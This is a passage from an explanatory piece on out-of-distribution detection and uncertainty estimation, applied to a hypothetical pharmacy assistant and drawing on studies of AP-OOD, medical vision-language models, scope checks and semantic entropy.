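Hofmann and colleagues give an example in which averaging removes the difference between familiar and foreign texts. Each familiar text has two tokens (words or parts of words), with embeddings near (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each foreign text has tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds of text average near (0, 0), so no measure of distance between averages can separate them.

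Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with a weighted one. With z₁ to z_S for the token embeddings and w for a direction that the method learns from familiar texts, the weight of token s is

exp(β w · zₛ) / (exp(β w · z₁) + … + exp(β w · z_S)),

where β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along w. The program computes the weighted average, multiplies it by w, and compares the result with the same quantity for the reference texts. It does this for several directions and adds up the squared differences.

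With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the token at (1, 1) in a familiar text gets 98% of the weight, so the result is about 1.93. In a foreign text, each token gets half the weight and the result is 0. The squared difference is 3.7, so the program can now distinguish the two texts. With β = 0, all tokens have equal weight, and with enough directions the score becomes the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

The researchers tested AP-OOD on a language model trained to summarise BBC news articles. The table shows the share of foreign texts accepted (FPR95):

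| Foreign texts | kNN distance | Mahalanobis distance | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and *Daily Mail* articles | 99.4% | 92.2% | 12.9% |
| Articles from many other news outlets | 88.5% | 64.0% | 5.8% |
| Reddit posts | 51.3% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Chat conversations | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Plain averages were good enough to identify chat conversations but almost useless for identifying news from another publisher. Such news can make a model fail in practice. Hofmann and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted".

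The improvement was much smaller on an English-to-French translation task, where AP-OOD still accepted 70.4% of out-of-distribution texts, compared with 77.1% for the best alternative. Both experiments also used models trained for one task on a known dataset. They show that a better summary of the tokens can improve a distance score, but they do not establish what counts as out-of-distribution for a general-purpose model.

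### Medical images and written descriptions

A vision-language model such as CLIP places images and written descriptions in the same embedding space. To classify an image, the user writes a description of each possible class, and the program picks the one most similar to the image. The user therefore chooses the classes at the time of use. A photograph of an eye with glaucoma is out-of-distribution if the only classes are "normal" and "diabetic retinopathy". If the user adds "glaucoma", the same photograph becomes in-distribution, although the model has not changed.

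The most common detectors for these models measure how well an image matches the descriptions and use no stored images. With s₁ to s_M for the cosine similarities between an image and M descriptions, a method from 2022 called maximum concept matching (MCM) computes

exp(sⱼ / τ) / (exp(s₁ / τ) + … + exp(s_M / τ))

for each description j and treats a low maximum as a sign that the image is foreign. The constant τ controls how strongly the result reacts to small differences. This is again a softmax, so it ignores the overall level of similarity.

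Ju, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models*, tested seven such models at the medical imaging conference MICCAI. They used eye photographs, chest X-rays and slides of lung tissue, with two known classes for each. The detectors had to recognise three kinds of foreign image:

- unseen diseases, such as glaucoma or COVID-19 pneumonia
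- the known classes under changed conditions, such as CT scans instead of X-rays, or colon tissue instead of lung tissue
- 300 everyday photographs from ImageNet.

They also tried more detailed descriptions, which mention features such as the affected organ and the appearance of the lesion. Finally, they combined these descriptions with LoCoOp, a method that fine-tunes the model on a few familiar images (50 in these tests). The table gives the AUROC for the model that classified the known classes best in each field:

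| Model | Detector | Unseen diseases | Changed conditions | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR (eyes) | MCM | 53.9% | 42.4% | 76.4% |
| FLAIR (eyes) | MCM, detailed descriptions | 66.7% | 87.7% | 82.4% |
| FLAIR (eyes) | LoCoOp, detailed descriptions | 74.1% | 62.4% | 88.3% |
| UniMedCLIP (chest) | MCM | 53.7% | 75.9% | 62.9% |
| UniMedCLIP (chest) | MCM, detailed descriptions | 71.1% | 82.5% | 35.1% |
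| UniMedCLIP (chest) | LoCoOp, detailed descriptions | 77.9% | 82.9% | 44.2% |
| QuiltNet (tissue) | MCM | 55.9% | 39.8% | 51.9% |
| QuiltNet (tissue) | MCM, detailed descriptions | 63.0% | 37.5% | 59.3% |
| QuiltNet (tissue) | LoCoOp, detailed descriptions | 69.5% | 49.9% | 66.7% |

With simple descriptions, MCM was barely better than chance at recognising unseen diseases. Detailed descriptions and fine-tuning helped, but the best result was only 77.9%. No method was best for every kind of shift.

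The results are strangest for everyday photographs, which should be the easiest to detect. In one setting, UniMedCLIP's AUROC was 13.3%, so in about 87% of pairs of one photograph and one chest image, the method rated the photograph as more familiar. Ju and colleagues observe that some medical models assign nearly all natural images to one class with high confidence.

Meta CLIP, a general-purpose model, had the opposite pattern. It couldn't classify the medical images, but it separated them from everyday photographs with an AUROC of 99%. A pharmacist or doctor who saw only the AUROC might wrongly conclude that the model was safe to use on medical images.

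The benchmark is small, with only two known classes in each field. In the published reviews of the paper by Ju and colleagues, one reviewer criticised this lack of variety and noted that no outside experts had checked how realistic the shifts were. The researchers replied that they had consulted medical experts when choosing the shifts. The scores also rely on written descriptions, so the results don't show how well reference images would have worked with the same models.

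Newer methods try to supply the missing classes. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) uses language models to propose names for things not on the user's list, so that an image can match one of those names instead. In *Hierarchical Vision-Language Learning for Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lai, Lu and colleagues (2025) create artificial foreign examples that are hard to distinguish from known diseases, and report better results than earlier methods on three public medical datasets. Proposed names can help with known diseases that the user left out, but are less likely to help with a disease nobody has described yet.

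### Checking whether a request is in scope

Reference matching becomes useful again for checking whether an input belongs to the pharmacy's service, rather than whether it is foreign to the model. The pharmacists know what they approved, so the references define the scope and the model's training data no longer matter. The method then correctly flags the question about Australia, even though the model can answer it.

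Shaheen and Mendelson studied scope checks with Gemma 2, an open language model, in versions with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that translates the model's internal activity into thousands of features, of which only a few are active at once. Many of these features correspond to recognisable topics, such as company earnings. Their detector works as follows:

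1. For each in-scope text, it keeps the ten most active features in each layer, after removing features that are active in almost any text.
2. It counts how often each feature in one layer is followed by each feature in the next.
3. For a new text, it uses these counts to estimate how probable the transitions are. Improbable transitions raise the OOD score.

This compares a text with patterns from the references rather than with individual references, but it also needs only in-scope examples. Shaheen and Mendelson compared it with a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a text becomes after the language model is fine-tuned on in-scope texts. The AUROCs were as follows, with the average of four tests for the news topics:

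| In-scope texts | Out-of-scope texts | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews (IMDB) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| One news topic | Three other news topics | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Five kinds of voice command | Weather and restaurant requests | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 150 kinds of request (CLINC150) | Requests of other kinds | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

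Both methods worked well on the film reviews and the voice commands. The likelihood ratio did worst on the news topics, and the transition method did worst on CLINC150, whose 150 kinds of request range from banking to car repairs. Shaheen and Mendelson explain that many of these requests activate the same broad features, which are too coarse to mark the boundary of the training distribution. They suggest that a larger model partly overcomes this, but the larger model did worse on the news topics and voice commands.

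Some of the detector's misses were hardly mistakes. When business news was in scope and technology news was not, it accepted technology articles about Intel's profits and Gateway's losses. Changing the threshold cannot correct an unclear scope, so an operator who finds such cases should first decide whether they belong in the service.

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues tested simpler distance checks, which are closer to what the pharmacy would use. One of their methods reduces each embedding to about 13 dimensions and draws a ball around the query. It takes a majority vote among the labelled training queries inside the ball and rejects the query if the ball is empty. The table gives the accuracy of this rule and of two standard distances:

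| Test | kNN distance | Mahalanobis distance | Ball rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 questions and other topics | 97.6% | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Substance-use questions and other topics | 97.6% | 80.0% | 94.4% |
| COVID-19 questions and attacks written by GPT-4o | 74.3% | 94.4% | 93.7% |
| Substance-use questions and similar attacks | 77.1% | 66.2% | 87.0% |
| Real messages from the 4chan attack | 70.6% | 76.1% | 76.1% |

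Questions on other topics were easy to reject. Messages about vaccines that had no answer in the stored material were harder to reject, and they are probably closer to what a real assistant receives.

Even the 76% for the 4chan messages may overstate how well the detectors worked. Three other detectors in the study had an accuracy of exactly 76.6%, or 154 of 201 messages. If 154 of the messages were out of scope, a detector that rejected everything would get the same result. This would fit the researchers' remark that most test queries fell outside the boundaries their methods had learned.

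In a larger test with 150 in-scope and 150 out-of-scope queries, a Gaussian mixture model accepted 134 of the in-scope queries but caught only 48 of the out-of-scope ones. GPT-4o, asked to judge the scope itself, accepted 126 and caught 89. Its overall accuracy was 72%, against 61% for the mixture model, although the paper describes the two as comparable. The mixture model is much faster, taking about 26 millionths of a second per query once the embedding is available, while GPT-4o takes more than three seconds.

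The pharmacy could use the fast check to reject obvious cases and send only borderline ones to a language model. It should set the threshold using real customer messages that staff have judged to be in scope. Customers make spelling mistakes and leave out details, so a threshold based on the pharmacists' carefully written questions would flag too many of their messages.

A scope check also can't show whether the assistant should help. A request for ways to get opioids without a prescription may lie close to approved questions about prescriptions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues therefore separate scope from permission and leave permission to a content filter.

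The method also works well for protecting a narrow classifier built on a general encoder. Suppose the pharmacy wants to sort photographs of tablets into 40 known products. It can embed labelled photographs with a general image encoder and store the average for each product. It can then assign a new photograph to the product with the nearest average, and flag the photograph if it is far from all of them. *ReMaD* (2026) uses Mahalanobis distance in this way to turn large pretrained models into classifiers that can also detect OOD inputs, without fine-tuning.

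The list of classes is fixed again, all inputs are photographs of tablets, and the pharmacy knows which examples define each product. The encoder's training data are still unknown, but the classifier has to recognise only these 40 products, and the pharmacy can test it on other products. However, *ReMaD* notes that a general encoder has not been trained to separate these classes, so it may not produce the clusters that the Mahalanobis distance assumes.

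### Estimating whether the answer is right

Distance can't show whether the pregnancy answer is wrong, so the pharmacy needs another check. A common method is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025) examines the assumption behind this method, that correct answers tend to resemble one another more than wrong answers do.

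Semantic entropy is a well-known version of this method. The program samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the share of answers in group c. Suppose the assistant answers the pregnancy question 15 times. If ten answers advise against ibuprofen, three recommend it and two only suggest asking a doctor, H is 0.86. If all 15 answers recommend it, H is 0 and the check finds nothing wrong.

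Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors of this last kind. They asked four language models questions about science and general knowledge, and sampled 15 further answers to each question. They called an error self-consistent if all the answers had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy detected the other errors well, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was between 0.36 and 0.54, about chance or worse. Self-consistent errors have almost no variation by definition, while correct answers sometimes vary, so the errors can look safer.

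The problem persists in larger models. Across nine models from the Qwen and Llama families, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Repetition therefore misses a growing share of the remaining errors.

For the pharmacy, the two checks have different gaps:

| Question and answer | Distance to approved questions | Agreement among repeated answers |
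|---|---|---|
| Near and right | Accepts it | Usually accepts it |
| Near and wrong | Misses the error | Catches the error only if the answers vary |
| Far and right | Flags it as out of scope | Usually accepts it, although it is out of scope |
| Far and wrong | Flags it as out of scope | Catches the error only if the answers vary |

Agreement is also more expensive, because the model has to write every extra answer, while a distance check needs one embedding and a search.

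A second model can catch some repeated errors. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Tan and colleagues therefore trained a probe, a small network that predicts errors from a language model's internal activity. They combined it with a second probe that reads another model's activity as that model processes the same answer. On self-consistent errors from a question set not used to train the probes, this raised the AUROC from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. The combination can still miss misconceptions that both models have learned.

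Developers can also train a model to predict its own accuracy. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) did this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten open language models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy on the test questions rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 after.

But the models had partly learned to predict their own consistency, meaning how strongly they preferred one option, whether or not it was right. Their confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training questions, but followed consistency on more distant ones. For one model tested on medical topics absent from its training, confidence correlated 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Its confidence was often high on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer.

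Yax and colleagues measured how far a question was from the training questions by averaging its cosine distance to the 100 nearest ones (a kNN distance). This suggests another use for reference matching. If the pharmacy trains a confidence estimate on questions with known answers, it can store those questions as references and rely less on the estimate when a new question is far from them. The distance then shows whether the estimate has been tested on similar questions, but not whether the answer is right.

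Other recent studies also found that confidence becomes less reliable on harder or less familiar questions:

- *Just how sure are you?* (2026) tests models that state their confidence when answering questions about medical images. With one existing training method, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 7 percentage points on one benchmark to 36 on a harder one. The paper's own method also got worse, with gaps from 6 to 31 points.
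- *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) compares five signals on biomedical questions, including agreement among five answers and the model's own rating from 1 to 5. When the questions became much harder, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, so the signals no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.
- *When Confidence Fails* (2026) adds uncertain wording to 500 medical questions or removes clinical information from them. Accuracy fell, but the models' confidence did not fall to match.

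Both of the pharmacy's checks would also fail when a customer leaves out important information. If a pregnant customer asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache but doesn't mention her pregnancy, her question is close to an approved one, and the assistant may answer yes every time. The pharmacists would have to make the assistant ask about pregnancy before it answers.
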